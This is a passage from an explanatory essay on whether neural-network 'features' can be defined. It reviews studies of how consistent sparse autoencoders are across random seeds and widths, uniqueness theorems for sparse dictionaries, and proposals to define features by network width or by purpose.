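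The definition could instead say that a large network reliably dedicates a *group* of neurons to each feature. Curves could then remain a feature even as the members of the group change. But the Bokmål and Nynorsk neurons also form a group, as do the cat and car neurons, so we would need another rule to decide which groups represent one thing. The definition was supposed to provide that rule.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

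If a network's activations had one obvious decomposition into features, SAEs should find it whatever their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed.

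They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

These figures limit how many latents could satisfy the dictionary version of the weak reading at those widths. A latent that appears in 95% of dictionaries has a 95% chance of appearing in any other one. If we treat shared latents as the same feature, at most about 44% of the latents in Pythia-160M and 32% of those in Llama 3 8B could appear that often.

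Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap between the SAEs fell as dictionaries got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might therefore have missed the country-name property, even though it is easy to understand.

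Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be much more consistent and that researchers should make consistency a standard requirement. They also pair latents one to one, but report the average cosine similarity instead of the share above a threshold. For TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each input, the average reached about 0.80 on language-model activations. An average of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents match. If matching latents had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.3, for example, about 77% would match.

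The two studies disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between TopK SAEs than between SAEs trained with the usual penalty. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on data they created from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But the TopK SAEs had the right number of latents and the right k, and nobody knows the right values for a language model, if there are any.

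Consistency is also not enough to show that a method has found real features. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Brzozowski and Chung (2026) of archetypal SAEs, a type that had seemed especially stable. Different runs agreed because they all started from the same initial dictionary. With independent starting points, archetypal SAEs had no advantage.

Another 2026 study in the same survey, by Gerasimov and colleagues, may explain why seeds disagree. It estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. The latents that tended to reappear carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs represent the same information along different axes. If so, the subspace may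 be a real property of the network even though no particular set of directions within it is.

The dedicated-neuron definition requires retraining the underlying network, which none of these experiments did. When researchers retrained GPT-2 models with new seeds, only about 1% to 4% of neurons had close matches across runs.

### When a sparse code is unique

Training with different seeds might produce different dictionaries because training fails to find the one correct dictionary or because no single dictionary is correct. Several theorems give conditions under which only one is correct, apart from the order and scale of its directions. These differences don't matter, because renumbering the directions, or doubling the length of one and halving its activations, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites Hillar and Sommer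 (2015), among others, for such theorems.

Song and colleagues adapt one of these theorems to SAEs. Suppose that at most k of a dictionary's directions are active on any input. The theorem requires that two different codes with at most k active entries never produce the same activation vector. The earlier example of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane fails this condition when all three can be active.

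The theorem also requires sufficiently varied data. If C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of d, a suitable collection of

k × C(d, k)²

examples is enough. Any two dictionaries that meet the first condition and reproduce all these examples exactly, with at most k active entries each, must then be the same apart from order and scale. For 16 directions with three active, the formula gives 940,800 examples. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions with 64 active, it gives about 10³⁶³. These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, so a unique dictionary may need far less data, but this version of the theorem can't guarantee it for a language model.

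Peng and colleagues' proof also covers dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K of M "atomic" directions. Under their conditions, no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active entries, and any dictionary with fewer directions needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs.

Coloured shapes show why this might be true and where it can fail. If blueness and squareness vary in strength independently, the nine-unit code with one active unit fails, because a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce an input that is strongly blue but only faintly square. But if both properties are either present or absent, the nine-unit code reproduces every input exactly with one active unit, while the six-unit code needs two.

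The theorem avoids this counterexample by requiring rich data. For every choice of K atoms, the data must include inputs that use no other atoms, with strengths varied enough that the inputs don't all lie in a few smaller subspaces. On-off properties don't meet this condition when K is 2 or more. Neither do properties that exclude each other, such as blue and red for a shape of a single colour, or Bokmål and Nynorsk. Properties that imply others also fail it, since no input contains a labrador without containing a dog. The dictionary might still be unique in some of these cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

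The error that remains even in wide SAEs suggests that real activations are also not exact sparse sums. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. It guarantees that such a dictionary recovers the most common atoms if its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible and it allows the right number of active entries. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary's width. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

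If the theory is right, SAEs of different widths should share many latents. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The figure was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions of high variance.

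This is good evidence that some features are stable, and is compatible with the large differences between seeds. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. A small core of common features could recur in every dictionary while most latents in wide dictionaries vary from run to run. Nobody has shown that the internal activations of language models have a similar core across these widths.

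The same experiments suggest a way to resolve the splitting dilemma. In a dictionary of 512 latents for one of the models, a single latent responded to at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, and narrower latents had taken over much of its role. With 131,072 latents, one latent again responded to at least 93% of each group, and the narrower latents remained. If neurons behaved like this, the general property would satisfy the strong reading despite disappearing at intermediate widths.

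However, the result seems to depend on how researchers limit activity. When Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, the general latent no longer disappeared. Dorrell showed that, under the usual penalty on the sum of activations, an optimal dictionary can't keep general and specific latents side by side. A generous limit on the number of active latents doesn't create the same pressure. An ordinary language model's training loss includes neither the penalty nor the limit, so these results don't show what its neurons would do.

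Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models with each other, which is closer to what a definition based on the task requires. The widest dictionaries for the two models had about 11,000 matching latents, or about 8% of each dictionary, when a match required activations to correlate at 0.7 or more. With a threshold of 0.5, there were 27,000. Some features therefore recur even in separately trained models, but the number depends heavily on the threshold.

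### Features relative to a size or a purpose

We could respond to these problems by giving up on a single set of features. The simplest way is to specify a width, so that f is a feature *at width n* if Pₙ(f) is at least 95%. Norwegian is then a feature at a width of 1,000, and Bokmål and Nynorsk are features at 10,000. Researchers can test such claims by training enough networks of the specified width, without assuming anything about larger ones.

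If we define the features of a network of width n as the properties that reliably get dedicated neurons at that width, we can't describe superposition, because no feature would ever be represented only by polysemantic neurons. We could instead define the features of a small network as the properties that get dedicated neurons in networks ten times as wide, but there is no clear reason to choose ten over two or a hundred.

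Another response is to accept features at every level of detail and record the network widths at which each has its own neuron. Perhaps "Norwegian" and "Bokmål" can both be features, just as a map of a country and a map of one of its cities can both be accurate. This approach keeps general properties that networks use and makes endless splitting harmless.

But a network would then have no single number of features. The family that split three times has one feature at the coarsest level, eight at the finest and 15 in total. Anyone claiming that a layer has more features than dimensions would have to specify a level. The levels may not form a neat hierarchy, because latents in wider dictionaries sometimes combine several broader ones. This approach also doesn't exclude mixtures such as "B or C", which may have reliable neurons at some width.

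A third possibility is to choose features to suit a purpose, as Leask and colleagues recommend for the width of an SAE. Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a useful decomposition, not a universal list. One unit for Norwegian is enough to find out whether a model recognizes the language, but to explain how it chooses between *ikke* and *ikkje*, we need to distinguish Bokmål from Nynorsk.

Researchers can choose units to explain a particular behaviour even if no canonical set exists, and they can check whether those units predict it. But this makes features depend partly on what researchers want to know, which Elhage and colleagues tried to avoid when they rejected a definition based on human understanding. Units chosen to explain one behaviour may also leave out whatever matters for another, so this approach gives up on a complete list of features, which could show that a model has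 no feature for deception.

A less subjective version would define features by how the network uses them. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest something similar when they define a feature as data that is useful for future computations. In the animals example, both "elephant" and "large" would count because later computations use both. For coloured shapes, the answer would depend on whether later layers use colour and shape separately or in combination. This version drops the requirement that a layer's features add up to its activation vector, and researchers must work out what the later layers compute before they can identify the features.
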